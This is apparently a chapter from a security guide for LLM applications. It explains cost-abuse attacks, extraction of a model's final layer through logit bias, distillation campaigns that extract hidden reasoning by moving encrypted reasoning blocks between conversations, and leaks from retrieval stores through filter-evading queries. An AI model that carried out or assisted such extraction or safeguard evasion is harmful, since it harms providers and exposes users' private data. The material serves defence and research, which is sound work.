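Agents need a budget for the whole task as well as for each request. Deleting old tool results saves money but can leave the agent without information it needs. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on twelve tasks that depended on earlier results, using models from two providers. When the software deleted those results, the agents completed only two tasks with each provider's model. When it replaced them with short summaries, the agents completed ten with one and eleven with the other. In a separate set of tasks built to accumulate unnecessary material, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising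 old results.

Fixed spending limits also interrupt legitimate work. In another of their experiments, an agent with a limit of 10 cents completed 13 of 24 tasks. It completed 22 when the software could raise the limit to 13 or 16 cents after checking that the agent had made real progress. The average cost rose only from 9.9 to 11.3 cents a task. Some of the improvement may have come from the larger budget, since the researchers did not test a flat limit of 16 cents. But requiring proof of progress also improves security, because a malicious tool cannot raise the limit just by keeping the agent busy.

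### When accounts are cheap

A limit per account restricts an attacker's total use only if the attacker cannot get many accounts. Suppose a false account costs 10 cents and the shop keeps its cap of 30 messages an hour. For $100 the attacker can buy 1,000 accounts, which can cost the shop $14,400 on the first day. A token budget reduces that to $2,160, still more than 20 times what the attacker paid. An assumption of 1,000 accounts is reasonable, since Anthropic has reported a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

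The shop can make accounts more expensive by checking users against its order records. If only customers with a recent order can use the assistant, an attacker has to buy something for each account. Customers then can't ask about a product before their first purchase, but this matters little if the assistant answers only order questions. A general chat product has no similar check and must rely on phone numbers, payment cards or identity documents, all of which can also deter honest users.

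Anomaly detection looks for behavior that differs from normal use, which is easier to spot in a narrow application. An answer of 18,759 tokens is extraordinary at a shop where a typical question uses 300, but on a general reasoning service it might be the answer to a difficult mathematics problem. Detectors that examined both question and answer missed Liu and colleagues' prompts 98.4% of the time, but those detectors looked for suspicious text. A simple alarm on token use would catch the same requests at the shop, though only after the model had written the first long answer. It would be less useful against 1,000 accounts that each used slightly more tokens than a typical customer. To find them, the shop would have to compare accounts, for example by their opening dates and how closely their questions matched.

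Charging for each request deals with the problem more directly. If users pay for their own tokens, an attacker who sends a million requests has to pay for them. But few shops could charge customers to ask about a late parcel, and planted text like that used by Kumar and colleagues would make honest users pay for the attack.

A website can instead make the visitor's device solve a small puzzle before each request, but it is hard to make the puzzle long enough to deter an attacker. A processor drawing 50 watts, with electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, would have to run for about two hours and 40 minutes to use 2 cents' worth of power, the cost of one programming request. No customer would wait that long. A two-second puzzle is tolerable but costs the attacker almost nothing in electricity, so it can slow a simple script but doesn't make the attack unprofitable.

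### A bill or an outage

A hard spending cap limits the total bill however many accounts the attacker has and however long his requests are, but it also lets him shut down the service. If the shop caps its spending at $100 a day, a thousand accounts each sending 30 two-cent requests an hour would spend $600 an hour and reach the cap in ten minutes. The shop would avoid a $14,400 daily bill, but customers could not use the assistant to track parcels for the remaining 23 hours and 50 minutes. The attacker could do the same the next day. Hourly caps would shorten each outage, but he could then cause one every hour.

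For a programmer's personal project, an outage is better than a ruinous bill. Willison wrote in July 2026 that fear of large bills had made him cautious about opening his own applications to the public, and that the relay market had made him more cautious. He called for strict caps, which would limit the bill at the risk of an outage.

Providers now offer part of what he wants. OpenAI has a hard spend limit, and Amazon's Bedrock service has budget actions, which Khan mentions. Khan also mentions settings at OpenAI and Anthropic that restrict the output or reasoning of a single request, but these cannot cap a month's bill because an attacker can send more requests. The shop could keep a running total on its own server, but only a cap at the provider would also stop a thief with the API key.

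The shop can still reduce the harm an outage does to customers. It could reserve part of the daily budget for people with a parcel on the way, so that a crowd of new accounts cannot spend it all. OWASP also recommends that an overloaded application keep some functions working instead of failing completely. When the budget runs out, the shop could replace the assistant with an ordinary tracking page that shows signed-in customers the delivery dates of their own orders and uses no tokens.

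## Copying a model through its answers

Some attackers send a model thousands of queries to collect its answers. With enough answers, an attacker may be able to work out some of the model's parameters (its weights), or train a different model to do the same things. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) calls these aims fidelity and accuracy. A copy with high fidelity gives nearly the same output as the original on every input. A copy with high accuracy only has to match the original's performance in some area, such as programming, and its parameters can be entirely different. Researchers have recovered only isolated pieces of commercial language models, but governments are now in dispute over the copying of the models' abilities.

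### Recovering a model's final layer

The last step in a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. That state is a list of h numbers, the hidden vector, and h is the model's hidden size. The final layer is a table of weights, W, with one row for each token and h columns. The model computes

scores = W × hidden vector

and then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden size. LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, has 32,000 tokens and hidden sizes from 4,096 to 8,192. The model therefore produces a long list of scores from a much shorter list of numbers, and this gives away the length of the shorter list.

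Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of five words and a hidden size of two. The table shows its scores for three prompts, A, B and C.

| Word | Row of W | A, hidden vector (3, 1) | B, hidden vector (1, 2) | C, hidden vector (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parcel | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| late | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| today | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| refund | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| hello | (−1, 2) | −1 | 3 | −4 |

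The attacker sees the scores but neither W nor the hidden vectors. He notices that every score for C equals the score for A minus the score for B. The column for any further prompt will also be a multiple of A plus a multiple of B, because the model has only two hidden numbers. He concludes that the hidden size is two. With a hidden size of three, a third prompt would almost certainly have produced a column that no combination of A and B could match.

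He also has most of the final layer. Columns A and B side by side form a five-by-two table equal to W × G, where W is the final layer and G is the two-by-two table of hidden vectors, which he cannot see. More scores would not reveal G, because a model with W × G as its final layer and the hidden vectors (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B would give exactly the same scores. He has therefore recovered the layer up to an unknown linear transformation, G.

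Real models round their numbers, so a new column is never an exact mixture of the old ones. Carlini and colleagues instead measured how much each independent component contributed and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the number of significant components stopped growing at 2,048. On GPT-2 Small, which has an official hidden size of 768, they found 757 and, on closer inspection, saw that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

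Commercial providers did not publish full lists of scores, but customers could see the log probabilities of the few most likely tokens and could add a bonus, known as a logit bias, to any token's score. By adding the bonus to a few unlikely tokens at a time, the researchers could move them into the visible group and reconstruct the full list. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the whole final layer of its ada model for $4 and of its babbage model for $12. Finding the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct cost $200. They estimated that extracting its final layer would cost about $2,000 but did not do it. OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were right.

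OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Using both features made the attack about ten times cheaper than using the bias alone, so a provider can raise the cost by refusing requests that combine them. Removing the bias would have stopped every version of the attack, but developers use it to control what a model writes. Another proposal was to add dimensions of random noise so that the model looks wider than it is.

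Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below the last one, because those layers do more than multiply and add. They also saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last layer. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), a theoretical paper, lists a few other parts researchers have extracted from language models, such as the method for choosing the next token. A visitor to the invented shop cannot begin an attack on the last layer, since the chat window shows text without scores and offers no logit bias. Even if it offered both, an attack like the one on ada, which needed up to 20 million queries, would take up to 76 years at 30 queries an hour.

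### Training a student on a teacher's answers

Distillation needs only text from the model being copied. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) defined it as prompting a model to generate outputs that can serve as training data for a different model. The first model is called the teacher and the second the student. The distiller chooses a set of tasks, sends them to the teacher, records the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student on the rest. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the distiller can target particular skills by choosing the tasks.

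This can take only a few thousand answers. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, an account of a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 study from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated and processed them with GPT-4o mini to produce 10,750 examples in two languages, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on those examples.

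In training, the student reads a task x and tries to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time. If the answer consists of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₖ, and q is the probability the student gives to each token, training adjusts the student's parameters to make

−log q(y₁ | x) − log q(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log q(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

as small as possible. A token to which the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to this sum, and one to which it gave a 90% chance adds only 0.1. The student therefore changes most where the teacher surprised it. Nothing in the sum refers to the teacher's parameters, so the student can have any size or design.

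The formula also shows why distillers value a teacher's reasoning. Suppose a customer asks when a parcel will arrive if it leaves on Thursday and takes three working days. The answer, "Tuesday", gives the student only one word to learn from and doesn't show that weekends are excluded. A trace of the teacher's reasoning would count Friday, Monday and Tuesday, and each step would add terms to the sum. In October 2026 Anthropic called such traces the most valuable kind of data for a distiller, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

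The student can then improve further through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. The teacher can also write the tasks or grade the attempts.

Most distillation is legitimate. Providers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells a service for distilling its models into small, task-specific ones. Adversarial distillation is the same technique used without permission. Toner told the Senate that the American companies treat it as a breach of their terms of service. The providers also object that a student can acquire a teacher's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, gives the example of a student that helps with cyberattacks when the teacher would have refused.

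### How much the student learns

Early evidence suggested that imitation was mostly superficial. According to ziyunli's AI-assisted reading notes, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) warned that distilled models copied a teacher's style without acquiring its abilities. On tasks unlike those in the training data, the distilled models barely closed the gap with the teacher. The paper appeared before providers sold models that reason at length, when imitators worked mostly from finished answers.

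OpenAI has since tested what the reasoning adds. It trained two versions of the same pretrained student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces, and the other from what a customer normally sees, which is the final answers, the tool use and a summary of the reasoning.

OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that, after the first round of training, the student with the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. After a further round of reinforcement learning, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing tested, and with less computing the other student did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that this is computing used while answering. Perhaps the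 exact traces taught the student to reason at length, which helps only if it has enough computing to do so.

OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. That conclusion is fair for a distiller who can use a great deal of computing per answer, but the study suggests that hiding the exact traces from others may help the provider little. Both students were distilled, so the comparison measures what exact traces add to ordinary output. It doesn't show how much the student with the summaries had already learned from the teacher, so it doesn't directly refute the 2023 finding.

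*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a 2026 conference paper, notes conflicting results on whether distillation or reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning more. ziyunli cites a 2025 experiment in which training on traces with wrong intermediate steps lowered performance by only about 3%, as long as the steps kept their order. If that holds generally, a distiller who cannot get the real traces could have another model write plausible ones.

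### The campaigns

OpenAI has complained about DeepSeek since January 2025, when the Chinese company released its reasoning model R1. In *OpenAI Seems Concerned That DeepSeek Copied Its Work*, Sherry reports that OpenAI claimed to have found evidence of distillation but declined to give details. Sherry also notes the irony that OpenAI faced lawsuits alleging that it had trained on millions of copyrighted works without permission.

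The first detailed public account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's requests included grading tasks, which would let Claude serve as the judge in another model's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thinks were meant to teach DeepSeek's models to avoid censored topics. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

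Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from the resale services described earlier. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Anthropic found the campaigns by examining activity across accounts. A single request for careful data analysis is ordinary, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

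In September, Anthropic described something closer to reselling. It said Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. People who thought they were asking Moonshot's Kimi were getting answers from Claude. This could also give Moonshot realistic questions and good answers to train on.

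OpenAI disclosed its own case on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The campaign began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users trying to extract hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that further investigation linked a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which OpenAI had fully disrupted by 28 July. OpenAI attributes a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but is unsure whether one group was behind all of the activity. Tom's Hardware notes that the attempts did not necessarily succeed and that OpenAI gave no success rate.

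The averages show how little a cap on each account would have done.

| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies' use of Claude, reported in February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Moonshot's relay to Claude, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |
| Extraction of OpenAI's reasoning, 24 and 25 July 2026 | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 |

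The shop's cap of 30 messages an hour would let an account send 670 messages in less than a day. Four requests would be far below any plausible limit.

The US government has made similar accusations. A White House memo of April 2026, reported by the security professionals' association ASIS International, accused China of deliberately distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the companies Anthropic had accused. It alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, that distillation is the core of their development strategy, and that the Chinese government probably knew. It also describes software that switches to another route when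 a provider blocks one.

### Which evidence is public

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September. It said they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Mediafax reports that Chinese officials had told their American counterparts much the same at talks in Chengdu in July, and had said they were willing to act on proven theft. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

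The ministry is right that the technique is common. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), argues in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that distilling closed models has always been a grey area. Ai2 trained its Olmo models partly on the outputs of closed models, and Nvidia trained much of its Nemotron family on the outputs of Chinese ones. He adds that Elon Musk's xAI turned out to have distilled OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI's lawyers questioned Musk about it in court. But these examples do not rebut the charge that the Chinese companies used thousands of false accounts to get around a ban.

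That charge rests mainly on records that outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic says it matched network addresses, payment methods and details in the requests, some of which corresponded to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This would be strong evidence if the records show what Anthropic describes, but its post does not reproduce them. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, which it already supported. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's September post, and OpenAI told him it was withholding further information for security reasons.

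The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. This is an error, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but the stated period would still be wrong. The error doesn't undermine the whole advisory, though it is a reason not to treat its details as established.

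Chinese researchers' own publications are the best public evidence that they train on American models' output. Reuters examined more than 300 scientific papers, patents and other documents. Besides the Shanghai study, Mediafax mentions Alibaba researchers who used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in several languages. But openly published studies like these are very different from a secret campaign through false accounts.

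In one independent test of a finished product, researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk captured hidden reasoning from American models, gave open models the first few words of it and compared how each continued. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that on some prompts Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced text strikingly similar to the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and an American one, Inkling, showed no such similarity to the Claude model. The researchers warn that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Moonshot might, for example, have trained on collections of Claude's reasoning that others had extracted and published.

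It is well established that Chinese developers distil American models and that large networks of accounts have tried to extract those models' reasoning. Linking a particular network to a particular company, and then to a particular model, depends much more on trusting the accusers.

### Protecting the reasoning

Providers hide the exact reasoning of their most capable models from customers. However, a model working through a long task needs its earlier reasoning at the next step. As Tom's Hardware explains, the provider can avoid storing this reasoning by sending it to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request. The customer cannot read the block, but the provider's system decrypts it for the model.

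That created the weakness the July campaign tried to exploit. The attackers moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and tried to get the model there to write it out. The researchers from Tübingen and elsewhere had independently done something similar with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using weaker models in each family. The encryption was not broken, but the model was again a confusable deputy because it could read text that the person asking could not.

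After the researchers' warning, the companies changed their systems and the same attacks stopped working. OpenAI has tied the reasoning of GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, to the conversation that produced it. If someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that came after it. OKDIARIO also reports that older models with weaker protections can no longer read GPT-6.2's reasoning. Anthropic has made similar changes, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5 only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

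An attacker can still ask for the reasoning in the conversation where it arises, so both companies use classifiers to catch such requests. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse them and scans the models' output, including anything sent to outside tools. Another layer of defense compares accounts. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, sometimes within two hours of a campaign's start. It has also begun charging for some blocked requests, so repeated attempts cost the attacker money.

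OpenAI tested its protections using six models that ran automated attacks and adapted to its systems' responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its initial protections, but 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

A distiller needs traces in bulk, so a 0.2% success rate is less worrying here than when one success is enough, as it is for someone who wants a neighbour's address. If the measured rates held in practice, collecting 10,000 earlier traces would take about 5 million attempts instead of 18,500. Collecting the same number of current reasoning traces would be easier, but would still take about 1.1 million attempts instead of 44,000. Making 25 times as many attempts would give the provider many more chances to notice him.

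The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic estimated, from real traffic, that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before. This measurement is less controlled than OpenAI's, because Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. KultureGeek adds that despite the fall, distillers may still be trying or may be using other providers. Anthropic admits that it does not know how long its safeguards will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

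Both results are self-reported, and no independent audit has confirmed Anthropic's. They also cover only the reasoning. A distiller can still collect final answers and summaries, which were enough to train the better student in part of OpenAI's experiment. Copying may therefore have fallen by far less than the 99% reported for extracted reasoning.

### Spoiling the lesson

A provider could also give the distiller answers that make poor training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the teacher chooses each token in its reasoning, so that a student learns less from the text while the teacher still gets its answers right. In a talk on the method, the presenter showed that when the teachers being compared were equally accurate, at about 80%, the defence lowered the student's accuracy from 62% to about 45%. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through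 Trace Rewriting* (2026) takes a related approach, rewriting the reasoning before anyone sees it.

The altered traces looked mostly reasonable but contained odd fragments, such as bits of computer protocol in an arithmetic problem about schoolchildren's money. Honest customers who read the reasoning would see these fragments too. The fragments might also reveal the defence, and the presenter expected that a distiller could get around it by writing suitable filters.

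The NSA, CISA and FBI similarly recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. But their advisory also describes distillers who run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling is unlikely to run such checks and may act on the altered answer.

### What honest users pay

Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000. A developer who sends a million requests a day could still lose up to 1,000 of them. Since 24 September 2026, that developer may also have to pay for them, because the charge for blocked requests includes those blocked by mistake. Anthropic loses money too, and claims to have turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

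The restrictions on moving reasoning can also break ordinary software. On several of its recent models, Anthropic no longer lets new API accounts edit the messages, tools or system prompt around a block of reasoning during a conversation. Anthropic acknowledges in its help pages that developers have good reasons for such edits, and it suggests ways to adapt. For example, an agent that deletes or summarises old tool results to cut token costs is making the kind of edit the rule restricts, so its developer may have to redesign it.

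Hiding a model's reasoning removes one way for users to check its work. If an assistant wrongly tells a customer that her parcel will arrive on Sunday, its developer would want to see whether it failed to account for the weekend or misread the order. A summary may leave out the step that went wrong, even though the developer pays for the whole trace.

Silent changes to answers are the most objectionable of these drawbacks, because users can't contest a decision they don't know about. Anthropic tried such changes with Claude Fable 5 for a different purpose, to limit the model's help with developing frontier language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that nobody can draw a clear line between such work and other AI research, including safety research, and predicts many false positives.

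Attackers can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible safeguard has to be stronger. Anthropic said that an invisible one could be narrower and cause few false positives, but it withdrew the practice and, in a statement quoted by Willison, called it "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests now go visibly to another model. The argument for openness seems even stronger for distillation, since large campaigns already test the answers they receive and individual users mostly do not.

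### A developer's own model and endpoint

Suppose the invented shop fine-tunes a model on years of its best replies to customers, and a rival wants to offer service of the same quality. The rival can ask the assistant ordinary questions and train a student model on the answers. If he needed 5,000 answers, as many as the Shanghai researchers selected, one account could collect them in a week without exceeding the hourly cap, and a hundred accounts could do it in less than two hours. The answers would cost the shop $15. A topic limit wouldn't stop him, because he wants answers to questions about orders.

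The account checks described earlier would make this harder, but the shop cannot answer its customers and also keep the answers secret. It should therefore consider what the rival gains, which is the assistant's manner and its information about the shop's policies, much of which any customer could learn. The rival does not get the order database. The loss would be more serious for a company whose product is the fine-tuned model, such as a service that drafts specialised contracts. That company might reasonably accept tighter caps and stricter checks on new customers.

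A developer who runs the model on its own server should also make sure the endpoint returns only text. An endpoint that returns token probabilities and accepts a logit bias from anyone offers the features that Carlini and colleagues exploited.

A distiller may find the developer's endpoint more valuable as a way to reach somebody else's model. If the shop's assistant runs on a leading provider's model and answers any question, a distiller who cannot buy access directly can send tasks through it at the shop's expense. The requests use the shop's key, so the provider may restrict the shop's account along with the rest of the network. The per-user pseudonyms that OpenAI recommends would help the shop and the provider find the accounts responsible.

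Limiting the assistant to parcels does help here, because someone trying to copy a model's programming and mathematics skills has little use for answers about parcels. The shop can make its endpoint even less useful for copying by keeping the model's reasoning on its own server, encrypted or not, and sending only the final answer to the browser. The researchers who recovered encrypted reasoning warned that it could contain passwords and API keys. OpenAI has fixed the flaw that let people read another user's encrypted reasoning once they had a copy, but a shop that never sends the reasoning to the browser doesn't have to rely on that fix.

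## Data reach: records and documents the application can read

A rival who copies the shop's assistant through its answers still does not have the order database. A dishonest customer may get at the orders themselves, because the assistant looks them up with a login that can read all of them. The most he could obtain through the assistant is its data reach minus his own entitlement. If R stands for everything the model can read or call up while answering, and E(u) for the data that user u may see, the exposure to that user is

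X(u) = R \ E(u),

which means everything in R that is not in E(u). At the shop, R contains the orders of 200,000 customers and E(u) contains one customer's, so X(u) is the orders of the other 199,999.

Exposure depends on who is asking. X(u) is empty for a member of the shop's returns team who is entitled to see every order and uses the same assistant with the same login. Exposure also changes when a developer extends the assistant. If the shop connects it to the payments table so that it can answer questions about refunds, R will include every customer's bank details, while each customer is still entitled only to her own.

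### The confused deputy

The shop's assistant can become a confused deputy, a program that uses its broad rights on behalf of someone with narrower ones. Suppose a customer gets the model to look up a neighbour's order. The database checks only the login sent with the request, and that login belongs to the shop and is allowed to read every order, so the database returns the neighbour's order. The shop's server had the signed-in customer's identity but did not pass it to the database.

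An ordinary tracking page can use the same login safely because its code requests only the orders of whoever has signed in, and a customer cannot change that by asking. nccdavid describes a model that compares financial records and can read several users' data at once, although the normal interface blocks each user from seeing anyone else's. An attacker can then use the model to get data that the interface would block.

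### Documents, databases, memory and sessions

Many applications find documents by meaning. They cut each document into passages, called chunks, and compute an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents what the chunk is about. When a question arrives, the application computes its embedding q and compares it with each chunk's embedding d, usually by

similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖).

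The application then gives the model the few chunks with the highest scores to use in its answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The scores don't depend on who is asking, so a confidential chunk that matches the question goes to the model along with the rest. This can cause a leak without an attacker. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) describes a user asking a medical assistant about the common side effects of radiation therapy. The assistant retrieves confidential files, and its answer includes details that identify a patient.

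A database lookup returns exactly what the query specifies, so the leak comes from the value the model fills in, such as the order number. Lookups that return only totals can leak too. If the assistant could count orders by address, a customer could ask how many parcels went to his neighbour's address last week and learn something about the neighbour without seeing any individual order.

Some assistants also save notes from past conversations and retrieve them later. A customer might mention that she is in hospital and wants her parcel sent to her sister. If the shop keeps all these notes in one store and searches it by meaning, another customer's question about hospital deliveries could retrieve her note. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), a paper on extracting the memories of agents, describes two earlier attacks on knowledge stores in which the attacker uses the material already obtained to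 choose the next query. In one, a small model guesses the text before and after each stolen passage, since a query that resembles the neighbouring text will probably retrieve it. In the other, the queries move from concept to concept.

Ordinary programming mistakes can also leak data between users' sessions. To save tokens, a developer might store answers to common questions and reuse them. If the shop stored the answer to "Where is my parcel?" without recording whose parcel it was, the next customer to ask would receive a stranger's delivery details. The model would have played no part in this error. Text that one user writes can also affect another user's session. nccdavid's example is an assistant that summarises a forum thread, where anyone who posts a comment can influence the summary that others read.

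### How much an attacker can extract by asking

Researchers have mostly studied document stores. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked 25 customised GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people build by adding their own instructions and files. They picked GPTs from fields such as law, finance and medicine, had each one generate questions about its subject, and used those questions to make it print the results of its file search. They extracted text from the files of all 25, with one query for 17 of them and two for the other eight. Queries yielded about 750 words on average.

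The researchers then sent 100 queries to each of two GPTs to see how much of the stored text they could rebuild. They recovered about 42% of a 77,000-word Harry Potter novel, but only 3% of a 1,569,000-word collection of Wikipedia articles. The larger store was no better protected, because 3% of it is about 50,000 words, more than the roughly 32,000 they recovered from the novel. The model may also have known the novel from its training, whereas the researchers chose articles too recent for that. These tests date from March 2024, and the models have changed since.

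A developer might tell the model not to repeat its documents, but when Qi, Zhang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the share of text they recovered fell only from 88.9% to 87.6%.

A filter can do better by blocking messages that ask for documents word for word, but an attacker can avoid asking. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Leaks*, a paper they first released in May 2025, describe an attack made up of questions an ordinary user might ask. It starts from the store's general subject, such as healthcare, and asks about related concepts. It avoids concepts like those that have drawn refusals, and moves on when the answers begin to repeat themselves. The researchers sent 256 questions to each of five stores and scored the results by

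score = different documents retrieved for answered questions / (k × number of questions),

where k is the number of documents the application gives the model for each question. A score of 1 means that every question was answered and brought up only new documents. The paper says the attack extracts "over 91% of text chunks", which sounds like nearly the whole store. It is actually a share of what the questions could have retrieved at most. With k at 4, the value the researchers give for their application, 256 questions can retrieve no more than 1,024 documents. The table converts the scores without defences into shares of each store.

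| Store | Entries | Score | Different documents retrieved | Share of the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon facts | 1,270 | 0.61 | About 625 | 49% |
| Legal contracts | 14,000 | 0.58 | About 594 | 4% |
| Harry Potter questions | 26,000 | 0.67 | About 686 | 3% |
| Medical conversations | 112,000 | 0.87 | About 891 | 0.8% |
| General knowledge | 5,330,000 | 0.65 | About 666 | 0.01% |

An application can also retrieve a document without copying much of its wording into the answer. The answers scored only 0.13 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 for wording shared with the documents. The researchers could still use answers to 512 questions to build a substitute for the Pokémon assistant, and the substitute got 43% of multiple-choice questions right.

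The attack was hard to filter. Three input defences used together completely stopped all three rival attacks tested, but the researchers' own attack still scored between 0.56 and 0.88. The researchers also tested two detectors, one of which examined the sequence of a user's questions. When set to wrongly flag 10% of honest activity, the detectors caught only 24% and 11% of the attack.

Whether such questions breach a data limit depends on what is in the store. If a publisher sells answers from a medical encyclopedia, each subscriber is entitled to any single answer, but someone who collects thousands of them is copying the product, much as a distiller does. If the store contains patients' conversations with their doctors, even one answer based on a stranger's conversation is a breach. The question can be worded identically in both cases. At the shop, "Where is order 48213?" is an ordinary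 question from the customer who placed it and an attempted leak from any of the other 199,999, so a filter that checks only the question cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Two benchmarks from 2026

Each new attack tends to come with its inventors' own tests, which makes comparison difficult. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, put six attacks through the same tests on 14 models, with 200 queries for each attack. They found that leakage is roughly the product of two quantities:

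leakage ≈ coverage × compliance.

Coverage is the number of different chunks the queries retrieve, divided by the most they could retrieve. The second measure, called compliance here, is the share of queries on which the model reproduces what it was given. The table shows one attack against a store of company emails.

| Model | Coverage | Compliance | Product | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
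| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.4% | 100% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 99.0% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 81.2% | 58.5% | 47.5% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 6.8% |

Coverage varied much less than compliance, so most of the difference came from how readily each model copied out its documents. DeepSeek-V3 was not safe either, since a different attack on the same emails got 64.4% out of it. Models that scored better on an instruction-following test also tended to leak more. The correlation was moderate (0.58) and rests on few models, but it gives developers little reason to expect a more capable model to fix the problem.

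Zhang, Dong and colleagues then added filters to an application that used DeepSeek-V3 and a store of financial questions and answers. A classifier that looked for suspicious intent cut the leakage from all six attacks to 2% or less. When the researchers disguised the request to copy as a harmless reasoning task, up to 59.6% leaked past the same classifier. A second filter, which blocked answers that were too similar to the stored text, reduced the maximum to 30%.

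In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) compared six attacks and four defences and concluded that none of the defences gave complete protection. One defence discards any document whose similarity to the question falls below a threshold. A high threshold stopped almost all extraction, but the search also missed much of what honest users needed. Having the model summarise its documents reduced copying in every attack, though a summary can still include another person's diagnosis.

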